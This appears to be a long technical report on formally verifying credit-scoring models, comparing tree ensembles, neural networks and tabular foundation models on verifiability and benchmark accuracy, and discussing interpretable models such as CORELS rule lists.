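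SViM has two ways of steering the search towards realistic people. The first uses the thresholds in the ensemble to divide each column into intervals, and measures the share of training rows in each interval. It multiplies these shares across all columns and looks for the pair with the highest product. The second finds combinations of up to three conditions that no training row meets, and excludes them from the search. With both methods on, the average distance between the counterexamples and the training data fell from 0.57 to 0.17.

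The restricted search produced a much more ordinary pair for the question about sex. Both people are 46 years old, self-employed, married and working 50 hours a week in a skilled trade, and the closest training row is a man of 45 with similar details. But the family relationship column in the census table lists both as "husband", including the woman. The first method misses this because it treats columns as independent. "Husband" and "female" are both common values, so the product of their frequencies is not especially low.

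This problem comes from the property as well as the search. "Change sex and keep everything else the same" is easy to write down, but some other columns carry information about sex. If the lender keeps those columns fixed, the second person is unrealistic, but letting them change too means somebody has to decide which ones. SViM can check properties in which several columns vary, since letting up to five vary made it no slower.

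Because SViM excludes empty boxes, its failure to find a counterexample also proves nothing about applicants who fall inside those boxes, as the first applicant of a new kind does. The first method avoids this risk because it ranks the counterexamples without excluding any. A lender who needs a proof for every possible applicant should run the unrestricted search first, then use the restricted one to judge how much any violation matters.

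### What network verifiers can do

Neural networks have verifiers too, and researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a set of networks and properties with a combined time limit of at most six hours. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, earned none if it ran out of time, and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

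α,β-CROWN, from a team based at the University of Illinois, won. It computes linear bounds on each unit's output, like the triangle around ReLU in the theory section, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose, with most of the work running on graphics processors. For smaller networks it can also use mixed-integer programming, as SViM does, so the best tools for trees and networks have more in common than the contrast between boxes and slanted regions suggests.

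The organizers gave the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and scaled the other tools' scores relative to it, so a tool could get full marks while leaving many questions unanswered. Kaulen and colleagues still describe network verification as an open problem.

That judgement covers everything from small controllers to large image classifiers, and a network for a lender's tabular data would be at the small end. A credit network with two layers of 50 units, for example, would have only 100 units. By 2019, according to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's review, researchers had proved limits on the outputs of controller networks with thousands of units and checked the robustness of a digit classifier with 1,481.

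One could also ask the same questions about such a network's sensitivity. A verifier can join two copies of the network, give both the same values for every column except age, and check whether one copy can approve while the other refuses. The joined network has 200 units, and the check fits the competition's format, which accepts a box of inputs and a condition on the outputs.

The number of units is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because a sensitivity check covers far more of the input space than a check around a single image. The sizes make it implausible that networks for tabular data are impossible to verify, but they do not show that a verifier would finish every check within an hour, as SViM did for trees.

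### Ten properties on both kinds of model

The closest comparison on a shared task comes from aviation. An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, used a huge lookup table to choose among five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. Its inputs were quantities such as speed and distance, so the data were tabular. Engineers compressed the table into 45 neural networks, each covering a different part of the input space. Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties that the system should satisfy and checked the networks with Reluplex. Under the eighth property, for example, if the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advice was to turn weakly left, the system must repeat that advice or report that there is no conflict.

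Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the exercise with trees in 2021. The original training data were not public, so for each of the 45 regions they drew two million random inputs and recorded the network's advice. The networks were known to break some of the properties, so whenever the advice violated one, they discarded that sample and drew another. For each region, they trained a boosted ensemble of 200 trees of depth 10 on half of the data. Every ensemble was more than 95% accurate on the other half. They then used VoTE to check each property on the ensembles it applied to.

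| Property | Ensembles that passed | Ensembles that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

VoTE reached a definite answer in all 175 checks, using a single processor core and about 200 megabytes of memory. Most checks took about a second, but the seventh property took half a minute and the eighth about ten minutes.

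The seven failures occurred even though the ensembles were highly accurate and no row of the training data violated any property. The ensembles broke the rules on inputs outside the training data, just as the small bank's tree in the first section broke a rule that all five customers obeyed.

The experiment is weaker evidence for choosing between trees and networks than it seems. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani did not run a network verifier on the same machine, so their times cannot show which kind of model is faster to check. The passed checks are not comparable either, because the trees were trained on answers with the violations removed. These ensembles also had fewer inputs than a table with twenty columns, which makes proofs easier. The two studies do establish that researchers could prove meaningful properties of both kinds of model on the same task. Researchers also found violations in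 both, which is a better reason to verify a model than to choose trees.

### Guarantees built in during training

In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE to check whether boosted classifiers for vehicle collisions always produced probabilities between 0 and 1. Verifying this for the largest ensemble, with 25 trees of depth 15, took almost two and a half hours, one of VoTE's slowest results that year. Apart from rounding errors, the property holds whatever the trees contain and needed no search, because the ensemble's last step is softmax, a function that turns any set of totals into positive numbers that add up to 1.

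Model builders can extend this idea to properties that matter more, most simply by leaving out a column. An ensemble or network that never receives the applicant's age cannot be sensitive to it, and nobody needs a verifier to prove that. This guarantee is limited, though, because a model without a column for sex can still infer it from family relationship, as the "husband" example shows.

Monotonicity takes more work. Common libraries for boosted trees let the user require that the score never fall as income rises. During training, the program rejects any split on income that would give the higher-income side a lower value. It also limits the values of later leaves on both sides, so that no leaf on the lower side can exceed its counterpart on the higher side. Each tree is then monotone in income, and so is the sum of any number of them. This one-line proof covers an ensemble of 800 trees,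 whereas a verifier may have to search through combinations of trees if the ensemble is unconstrained.

The constraint also rules out some harmless models. Suppose one tree adds 3 points for incomes of 30 or more and another subtracts 1 point for the same incomes. Together they add 2 points, so the ensemble is monotone, but constrained training would never allow the second tree. The effect on accuracy depends on the data. If repayment does improve with income, the constraint mostly stops the model from learning accidental dips in the training data, and it may even improve accuracy. If repayment actually gets worse over some range of incomes, the constraint forces an error there. A lender can measure the effect by training the model with and without the constraint and comparing the two on customers who weren't in the training data.

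Networks can have the same guarantee. If every weight on every path from income to the output is zero or positive, and each unit's function never decreases, then a higher income cannot lower the score. But with ReLU units, each extra thousand of income must raise the score by at least as much as the previous thousand did, because sums with positive weights and the ReLU function both preserve upward-bending curves. Lenders would usually expect the opposite, since an extra thousand matters less to somebody who is already rich. Designers can avoid this problem by using units whose output levels off. Boosted trees don't have it, because a sum of rising steps can level off wherever that fits the data.

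Built-in guarantees therefore narrow the gap between tree ensembles and neural networks. A lender can guarantee monotonicity with either, although trees make it easier. Local robustness and low sensitivity to a column that the model needs are harder to build in. Training on noisy data in the vehicle study encouraged robustness but did not guarantee it, and lowered accuracy by up to 1.2 percentage points. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani still had to run the verifier afterwards. Varshney and colleagues list training methods that reduce sensitivity as future work.

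### Models that read the whole training table

Tabular foundation models raise a difficulty that neither ordinary networks nor trees have. They are transformers, a type of network also used for language, trained in advance on many tables. To score an applicant $x$, such a model also takes the table $D$ of the lender's past customers as input, so it computes $F(x, D)$. An ordinary model computes $f(x)$, because training has already turned the past customers into fixed numbers.

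A property such as "a higher income never lowers the score" now has two meanings. It may refer to one table, in which case the verifier holds $D$ fixed and searches over applicants. The proof then no longer applies once the lender adds a customer or corrects an old row. Retraining an ensemble also invalidates its proofs, but editing the database does not change the ensemble. A lender could get the same stability by freezing the table, but would lose easy updates.

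Alternatively, the property may have to hold for every table the lender might plausibly use. The past customers' records then become part of the input. With 10,000 customers, 20 columns and one outcome each, the verifier has to reason about 210,000 more numbers, and someone has to define which tables are plausible. Sensitivity also takes on a new meaning, because changing one customer's record could change the decision about another.

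Even with a fixed table, the transformer is hard to verify exactly. It weighs the table's rows with softmax, a smooth function with no linear pieces, so splitting the problem into cases does not produce the exact linear formulas that make ReLU networks tractable. Existing tools can still compute bounds. According to the entrants' descriptions in Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both support transformers. But PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks, and a tool that supports an architecture may still be unable to prove anything useful about a large model of that type.

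A lender could avoid the problem by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. The collision-avoidance study used this method to train tree ensembles on the networks' advice. The lender would verify the ensemble and use it for the actual decisions, so the proof would apply to the model in use. The foundation model would only supply training data, and the lender would lose any accuracy the ensemble failed to reproduce.

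## Accuracy comparisons on benchmarks and in the field

A lender that chooses tree ensembles for their verifiability may lose some accuracy, and so make more bad loans or refuse more people who would have repaid. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) cites *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) and two other benchmark studies in which tree ensembles beat networks trained from scratch on each dataset.

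On that evidence, the lender gave up no accuracy by choosing tree ensembles, which predicted better than neural networks and also looked easier to verify. Tabular foundation models have since changed the comparison.

### How a tabular foundation model predicts

A tabular foundation model takes the lender's records of past customers and their outcomes as input along with the new applicant's row, so the lender does not have to train it. Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one such model, which the company sells to businesses. The classification version has 53 million weights, none of which change when it computes the applicant's probability of default in a single pass through the network.

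TabPFN-3 first works down each column and relates every value to the values of the past customers, so that it can tell whether an income of 40 is high or low for this lender. It then works along each row and compresses the person's values into one list of numbers. Finally it compares the applicant's list with the lists of the past customers, which also carry the information whether each of them repaid. The predicted risk is a weighted average of what happened to those customers:

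$$p=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n y_n.$$

Here $y_n$ is 1 if past customer $n$ defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weights $\alpha_n$ are positive numbers that add up to 1. A customer whose list resembles the applicant's gets a larger weight. If a lender had only three past customers, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the one with weight 0.3 had defaulted, the predicted risk would be 30%. (The model computes several such sets of weights and averages them. It also repeats the procedure on rearranged and rescaled copies of the table.)

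This last step resembles how a loan officer remembers similar cases. But 53 million numbers determine which cases count as similar, so the resemblance does not make the model readable.

TabPFN-3 learned to measure similarity by training only on artificial tables. For each table, a program randomly chooses cause-and-effect relationships between variables and uses them to generate rows. Some variables become columns and one becomes the outcome. The network receives the outcomes for some rows and predicts the rest, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors.

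Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by a competing company, gives the theory behind this training. Many different processes $\phi$ could have produced the lender's table $D$. The best possible prediction for an applicant $x$ combines the predictions of all of them, each weighted by how plausible that process is in the light of the table:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi.$$

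Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic range of processes, but a network trained on enough artificial tables approximates it. The approximation is good only if the real table resembles the artificial ones. The theory may also explain why these models do well on small tables. A tree ensemble trained on 500 customers uses only the data from those 500, while a foundation model also uses general patterns learned from the artificial tables.

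### The TabArena leaderboard

TabArena is the standard public leaderboard for models of tabular data. According to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it has 51 datasets of 748 to 150,000 rows from fields that include finance and healthcare. On datasets with two possible outcomes, it scores models by ROC AUC. In lending, ROC AUC is the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

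The leaderboard sums up the results with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each dataset supplies a series of matches, in which two models predict the same held-out rows and the more accurate one wins. The program then chooses ratings that fit the wins and losses as well as possible. If one model leads another by $D$ points, its implied chance of winning a match is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

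A model with a 200-point Elo lead over another is expected to beat it 76% of the time, and a 400-point lead raises that to 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so TabArena sets the scale by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are the three usual programs for gradient boosting, and RealMLP is an ordinary neural network trained separately on each dataset. For these four, the table gives the strongest version, which searches for good settings and combines several of the resulting models. The last column is calculated from the formula.

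| Model | Kind | Elo | Implied chance of beating LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 96% |
| LimiX-2 | foundation model | 1,948 | 96% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 93% |
| TabPFN-3 | foundation model | 1,626 | 78% |
| RealMLP | ordinary network | 1,476 | 59% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,411 | – |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,400 | 48% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,359 | 43% |
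| Random forest, default settings | trees | 1,000 | 9% |

Boosted trees have been roughly as accurate as ordinary neural networks, and foundation models have surpassed both. The leading model also changes quickly. In May, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3 outperformed every other model on TabArena in a single pass, but by October it ranked twelfth. According to Neuralk-AI, a newer version of LimiX-2 ranked first among 109 entries on 16 November, with a rating of 1,998. Kumo-Tabular had 1,971, and Neuralk-AI's own model, Seldon, was fourth with 1,904.

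Ratings from different tables are not comparable, because they depend on which models are included. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) rates 37 methods on the same 51 datasets and puts TabPFN-3 at 1,729 and the strongest LightGBM entry at 1,483. Both ratings are higher than in the table above, and the gap between them is 246 points instead of 215. The formula is also only an approximation. Seldon is rated 94 points below LimiX-2, which implies that it should win 37% of their matches, but it won 32%.

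A more serious problem is that Elo counts wins without regard to their size, so a lender deciding whether to use trees cannot tell from an Elo gap whether the higher-rated model would prevent many defaults or only a few. Kong and colleagues address this by reporting the average error beside the rating. On the datasets where the outcome is a quantity, Google's model TabFM leads a tuned RealMLP by 432 points, which implies that it wins 92% of the time, yet its error is only 4% lower. On the classification datasets, its lead is smaller, at 332 points, but its error is 18% lower.

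These averages also cover tasks that have little to do with credit. Eight of TabArena's datasets concern finance, and Neuralk-AI reports that Seldon, a foundation model, came in the top three on six of them. It was the most accurate model on credit-g, the German credit data. Varshney and colleagues trained their ensembles of up to 800 trees on the same dataset, and verification worked well there.

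### Large tables, unfamiliar groups and later applicants

TabArena tests a model on rows drawn at random from the same table as its training rows. That suits an investigator looking for fraud among old transactions, but not a bank trying to stop fraud as it happens, because the bank's new transactions all come later than the training data. Lending has a similar problem. A random test mixes customers from the same months into the training and test data, so it can overstate the accuracy of a model that relies on temporary conditions.

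*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark, BeyondArena. (IID means "independent and identically distributed", the statistical assumption behind random tests.) The benchmark contains 142 datasets chosen from 1,128, each with 100 to 1 million training rows. For 103 of them, a random test matches real use. The other 39 need either a temporal split, where the test rows come later than the training rows, or a grouped split, where the test rows come from groups absent from the training data. A grouped split is appropriate when, for example, a model is trained on data from some hospitals and must predict for patients at another.

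The team compared eleven models: three foundation models, five kinds of tree ensemble, two ordinary neural networks and a linear model. They tuned the conventional models on each dataset using up to 25 random settings, and ran the foundation models as released. Foundation models were significantly better than all the others on 50% of the datasets. On a further 20%, at least one foundation model matched the best conventional one. Conventional models were clearly better on the remaining 42 datasets.

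To find out what those 42 had in common, the team fitted a linear model that predicted the best foundation model's rank from each dataset's traits. Only two traits, more than 100,000 training rows and grouped splits, had a significant effect once the others were held constant. Temporal splits also looked harmful in the raw results, but 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest, so most of the harm seems to come from size. This is weak reassurance for a lender, because it rests on the 43% of temporal datasets with 100,000 rows or fewer.

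The foundation models' weakness on large tables is partly an effect of how the team scored them. Two of the three did not run on tables with more than 100,000 rows, so the team gave them the score of a default random forest on those tables. The third, TabICLv2, did run on the 22 largest datasets, as did TabPFN-3, which the team added for this analysis, but both fell far behind their rivals. This result is hard to reconcile with Prior Labs' announcement that TabPFN-3 beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows. The collections of datasets may differ, and BeyondArena also includes tuned networks among the rivals, while Prior Labs' claim covers only boosted trees.

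Data preparation affects the results for grouped splits. Where each row has its own outcome, the official procedure deletes the column that identifies the group. When the team kept that column, the model rankings changed considerably and TabPFN-2.6 improved greatly.

Among conventional models, networks often win on these difficult datasets. On BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets, Cheng and colleagues give the strongest RealMLP entry an Elo rating of 1,206, compared with 1,169 for CatBoost and 1,143 for LightGBM. (BeyondArena sets a default XGBoost at 1,000, so these ratings can't be compared with TabArena's.) A lender whose table is too large for a foundation model therefore can't conclude that trees are the most accurate choice, but they are close, since RealMLP's lead implies that it beats CatBoost only 55% of the time.

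TabPFN-3's successor narrows the gaps. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, ranks it first on BeyondArena overall, although tuned networks still did best on grouped, temporal and large data. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, the new model matched the best conventional models on grouped and temporal splits. For some of the grouped datasets, however, Prior Labs gave its own models the group identifier, which the official procedure deletes. By October, Kumo-Tabular had overtaken TabPFN-3.5 on the classification datasets, with 1,405 points to 1,377. Those ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular beats the best CatBoost entry 80% of the time and TabPFN-3.5 does so 77% of the time. The corresponding figures against the best trees on TabArena are 96% and 93%, so the two models' advantage over trees is smaller on BeyondArena's harder data.

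Nearly all this evidence comes from people with a stake in the results. *Beyond IID* has ten authors, of whom four are affiliated with Prior Labs, several helped build TabPFN or TabICLv2, and one helped develop RealMLP. Two of the four Prior Labs affiliates also help maintain TabArena. These ties make their findings against foundation models more convincing, because they had no commercial motive to report that TabPFN-3 fails on large tables. Their findings in favour of these models deserve more caution, although Prior Labs' competitors now hold the top places on the TabArena leaderboard.

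The second premise of the argument for trees, that they sacrifice little accuracy, depends heavily on how many past loans the lender has data on. A national bank with half a million would probably lose little accuracy by using a well-tuned tree ensemble, but these results suggest that a credit union with 3,000 would lose noticeably more.

### Distillation into trees

The credit union might hope to deploy trees that keep the foundation model's accuracy. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pocket Foundation Models* by training ordinary tree ensembles to imitate foundation models on 153 classification datasets. They work for Lexsi Labs, a company whose software library includes the method, and their main aim was speed.

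If the lender uses the foundation model to score a past customer already in its table, the model looks up the recorded outcome and returns a probability very close to 0 or 1. The imitating ensemble, called the student, then learns nothing beyond the recorded outcomes. Tanna and colleagues therefore divided the training rows into five parts. The foundation model, called the teacher, read four parts and predicted the fifth, and they repeated this until every row had a prediction made without its outcome. These predictions let the student distinguish between customers with the same outcome. If two customers both repaid, but the teacher gave one a default risk of 5% and the other 40%, the student learns that the second was riskier.

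The student then trained on a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the real outcomes. The headline result used TabICLv2 as the only teacher and XGBoost as the student, with these mean AUCs over the 153 datasets:

| Model | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| XGBoost without a teacher | 0.872 |
| CatBoost without a teacher | 0.876 |
| XGBoost student | 0.882 |
| TabICLv2, the teacher | 0.908 |

Imitation raised XGBoost's mean AUC by 0.010, and learning from two or three teachers at once added less than 0.001 at best. Compared with CatBoost, the best ordinary tree ensemble, the student closed 0.006 of a 0.032 gap, or about a fifth. Tanna and colleagues report that the student keeps 96.5% of the AUC of the best teacher on each dataset. That figure is generous, because CatBoost, which had no teacher, already reaches more than 96% of TabICLv2's mean AUC.

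The student's advantage over CatBoost is also fragile. It won on 51% of the datasets, by 0.021 on average, and its average loss on the others was 0.010. Each result comes from a single run with one random seed, so the figures for individual datasets could change in a repeat run. CatBoost is a "tuned" baseline in the abstract, but according to the description of the methods, all the tree baselines used 300 trees of depth 6 with "no per-task tuning". This discrepancy matters because the margin is so small. In Cheng and colleagues' table for BeyondArena, the strongest CatBoost entry leads CatBoost with default settings by 50 Elo points, which implies a win rate of 57%. A lender might gain as much from a few hours of tuning CatBoost as from distillation.

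The student, an ensemble of 300 trees of depth 6, is small enough for the verifiers described earlier. It has at most 19,200 leaves, fewer than the 25,600 possible in 800 trees of depth 5. But the model the lender would be verifying still has most of the accuracy gap.

### From AUC to missed defaults

A credit manager wants to know how many bad loans a difference of 0.032 in AUC represents. That depends on how scores are distributed among customers who repay and customers who default. Suppose, for example, that repayers' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that defaulters' scores follow the same distribution shifted upwards by $d$.

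The AUC is the chance that a random defaulter scores higher than a random customer who repays. The difference between two such scores is itself normal, with mean $d$ and variance 2. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}).$$

Suppose also that the lender accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%, meaning it refuses one in ten of the people who would have repaid. It must then refuse applicants who score above 1.282, because a standard normal variable exceeds that value 10% of the time. The share of defaulters who score above this cutoff is $\Phi(d-1.282)$.

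For CatBoost, $\Phi^{-1}(0.876)$ is 1.155 and $d$ is 1.634, so it catches $\Phi(0.352)$, or 63.8%, of defaulters. The table's figures for the other two models come from the same steps.

| Model | AUC | $d$ | Caught out of 1,000 defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.876 | 1.634 | 638 |
| XGBoost student | 0.882 | 1.676 | 653 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.908 | 1.879 | 725 |

Choosing CatBoost over TabICLv2 would let through 87 more of every 1,000 defaulters, and distillation would catch 15 of those. The lender could instead catch 725 with CatBoost by refusing more people, but its false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to 15%. Among 9,000 applicants who would have repaid, it would refuse 450 more, and these are the people the proofs were meant to protect.

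These numbers are based on an average and are not a forecast for any particular lender. The 153 datasets come from many fields, and some have up to ten possible outcomes. CatBoost's AUC varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.126, about four times the gap in question. On cmc, a dataset with nine columns, the student scored 0.774, ahead of its teacher at 0.766 and CatBoost at 0.721. The plain tree ensemble was the best choice on internet-ads, which has 1,558 columns. CatBoost scored 0.978 there, compared with 0.972 for the teacher and 0.950 for the student.

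The distilled student beat CatBoost by an average of 0.011 on datasets with at most 21 columns and by 0.001 on wider ones. A loan table with twenty columns falls in the first group, where the student's lead was larger. But the lender can check which model does best on its own data by holding back its most recent loans, running each candidate on them and counting the defaults it would have caught.

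### Comparisons from lending, fraud and medicine

Older studies of real credit data found little difference in accuracy between trees and ordinary neural networks. *A comparison of Deep Learning performances with other machine learning algorithms* (2019) tested how well models predicted which customers would fall 60 days behind on their payments over twelve months. XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.7822 and a deep network 0.7794 on the same inputs. Under the assumptions above, that is a difference of about 5 defaulters in 1,000 in favour of the trees. Both AUCs are far below the benchmark averages, which suggests that there is much consumer credit risk that no model could predict from the tabular data.

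*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) proposes a hybrid of a deep network and boosted trees. In its comparison of methods, deep networks benefited most from additional training data, which fits RealMLP's good results on BeyondArena's largest datasets.

Foundation models appear to have a smaller advantage on medical benchmarks than on TabArena. TabBench-Bio collects 46 biomedical datasets, each with at most 100 training rows and up to 10,000 columns. In the November standings that Neuralk-AI reproduces, Kumo-Tabular leads a default random forest by 240 points, which implies that it wins 80% of the time, compared with a lead of 971 points over the same baseline on TabArena. A hundred patients may provide too little information for any model to do much better than the others, even with thousands of measurements on each patient. These figures come from research datasets. A hospital that used a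 model on patients unlike those in the training table would also face the difficulty of grouped splits.

Fraud detection also requires speed. A fraud scorer must answer within 2 milliseconds, according to Tanna and colleagues. In their tests, TabICLv2 took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while CatBoost took 1.2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. That difference would be reason enough to use trees for card payments even if nobody ever verified them. They add that credit scoring and patient triage also need faster answers than TabICLv2 gives, which is hard to believe, since a mortgage applicant can wait a sixth of a second.

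The largest gains that lenders and banks now report from transformers come from models that read a customer's transactions in order, with their amounts and descriptions. A conventional credit model instead reads one row per customer, in which a column might hold average monthly spending. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that one such transformer, nuFormer, predicted credit default with a test AUC 1.25% higher than that of a LightGBM baseline. The paper calls this three times the gain from a typical model launch. The company put the models into production for more than 100 million users. If the starting AUC were 0.782, as in the 2019 credit study, a 1.25% relative increase would mean catching about 19 more defaulters in 1,000 under the same assumptions.

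The input and the model changed together, so that gain does not show that networks predict better than trees on tabular data. To separate the two effects, a lender would need to test both trees and a network on the old columns and on information drawn from the transactions. If trees with the new information did as well as the network, the new information would explain the improvement.

*Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) compares XGBoost on tabular data with a transformer that processes sequences of transactions, and the transformer does far better. The paper also tests a logistic regression, one of the simplest models available, on the summary that the transformer produces for each customer. At some settings, this performs almost as well as the complete transformer, so a good summary of the transactions seems to matter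 more than the model that makes the final decision. The type of network that produces the summary also matters, because the same logistic regression does much worse with summaries from an older type.

A bank could therefore let a transformer summarize each customer's transactions and pass the summary to a tree ensemble as additional columns. The final model would still consist of trees and would keep much of the gain from the new input, but the proofs would cover much less. A verifier could prove that changing one of these columns alone never reverses a decision, but the column would hold a number that the transformer computed from thousands of purchases, and nobody could say what it meant. If the bank wanted to prove that one more payment to a pharmacy could not turn an approval into a refusal, it would have to verify the transformer as well.

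## Studies of interpretable models and the people who use them

Rudin wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use models that people can read. She argues that they would lose little or no accuracy by doing so. A proof about a large tree ensemble does not meet her goal, because it does not make the ensemble readable.

### How an explanation can misstate a model

A lender with an unreadable model can attach a post-hoc explanation to each decision, often produced by a simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree for 90% of applicants, the explanation misdescribes the decision for the other 10%, and no applicant can tell which group they are in.

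An imitation can agree with a model almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for its decisions. Suppose a lender's model uses contract length and never uses age, but older customers tend to have longer contracts. An imitation could use age instead and still reproduce most of the decisions. If the lender used the imitation to explain its refusals, it would wrongly tell people that it had refused them because of their age. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the commercial score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the fitted model could use race even if COMPAS does not.

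A score can also leave out a factor that the user needs to consider. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to weigh it themselves. Judges would notice this omission if they could see the formula, but without it they may assume that the score already reflects how serious the charge is.

Rudin also worries about typing errors, because COMPAS uses more than 130 answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error. The figure is 18% for a table with twenty columns and 3% for a model with three inputs. This objection applies more to long questionnaires than to unreadable models, since an ensemble of 800 trees that used three columns would also have a 3% chance of an input error.

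### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict for tables whose columns have clear meanings. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by reading its models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Rudin allows that some high-stakes task might need a black box but says she has never encountered such a task. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further, claiming that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model.

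The theory behind this claim concerns the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it for a class $\mathcal F$ of models as

$$\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

Here $\hat L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat f$ is the best model in the class, and $\theta$ is a tolerance. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of past customers and the tolerance is one percentage point, every tree with an error of up to 21% is in the set.

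Limited data make it hard to choose between such models. On 1,000 test customers, a measured error of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a lender may be unable to tell whether a model with an error of 21% is really worse. Rudin argues that if many different models fit about equally well, a simple model is probably close to some of them and therefore fits well too.

This step is plausible, but it can fail. Suppose people default exactly when an odd number of ten yes-or-no columns contain a "yes", and all combinations are equally common. A tree needs 1,024 leaves to capture this rule, and a tree with fewer than ten levels does no better than chance. A huge number of large trees would be nearly perfect, each wrong about a few combinations, but no small tree could match their accuracy. Credit data are unlikely to look like this, but that needs to be checked. Semenova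 and colleagues' proof that a good simple model exists relies on assumptions about how closely the simpler class of models can approximate the more complex one.

Semenova and colleagues' experiments support the argument better than the proof does. On 52 public datasets, they measured the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of all models in a class that belong to its Rashomon set. They used trees of increasing depth for classification and polynomials of increasing degree for predicting quantities. In every case, as the models became more complex, the best model's error fell at first while the ratio held steady or rose. Then the error levelled off and the ratio dropped. They found that the turning point was often a good choice of complexity. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that the ratio drops because a more complex class gains bad models faster than good ones.

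A high Rashomon ratio alone proves little, because the definition compares each model with the best in its own class. If a class contains only useless models, they may all belong to its Rashomon set. The error also levelled off as the trees got deeper, which is better evidence because it shows that extra depth stopped helping. A different kind of model might still do better.

That possibility matters more now than it did when Rudin wrote. She suggested measuring accuracy against boosted trees, which tabular foundation models have since overtaken on many benchmarks. On those benchmarks, a scorecard or an explainable boosting machine that only matched boosted trees would be less accurate than the foundation models.

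Semenova and colleagues recommend running several standard methods first and looking for a simple model if they all perform about equally well. A lender can still follow this advice, provided the methods include a foundation model. If logistic regression, boosted trees and the foundation model perform about equally well on recent loans, the lender can probably find a readable model that does too, but there is less reason to expect this if the foundation model is clearly ahead.

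### Short rules for predicting arrests

Recidivism is the strongest case for Rudin's claim about accuracy. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, introduced a program called CORELS. It searches for the list of if-then rules that minimizes

$$\text{share of people misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

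In this study, the penalty for each rule, $\lambda$, was 0.005, so an extra rule was worth adding only if it corrected at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of 6,217 people. CORELS proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total of training error and rule penalties. It typically found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal in about a minute. The proof applies only to the training data, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new people.

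The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Within two years, 46% of them faced a new charge. A typical list from CORELS works as follows:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
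4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and tested the method on each part after training it on the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS and 54% for predicting "no new charge" for everyone. An even shorter list, using only age and prior offences, did about as well.

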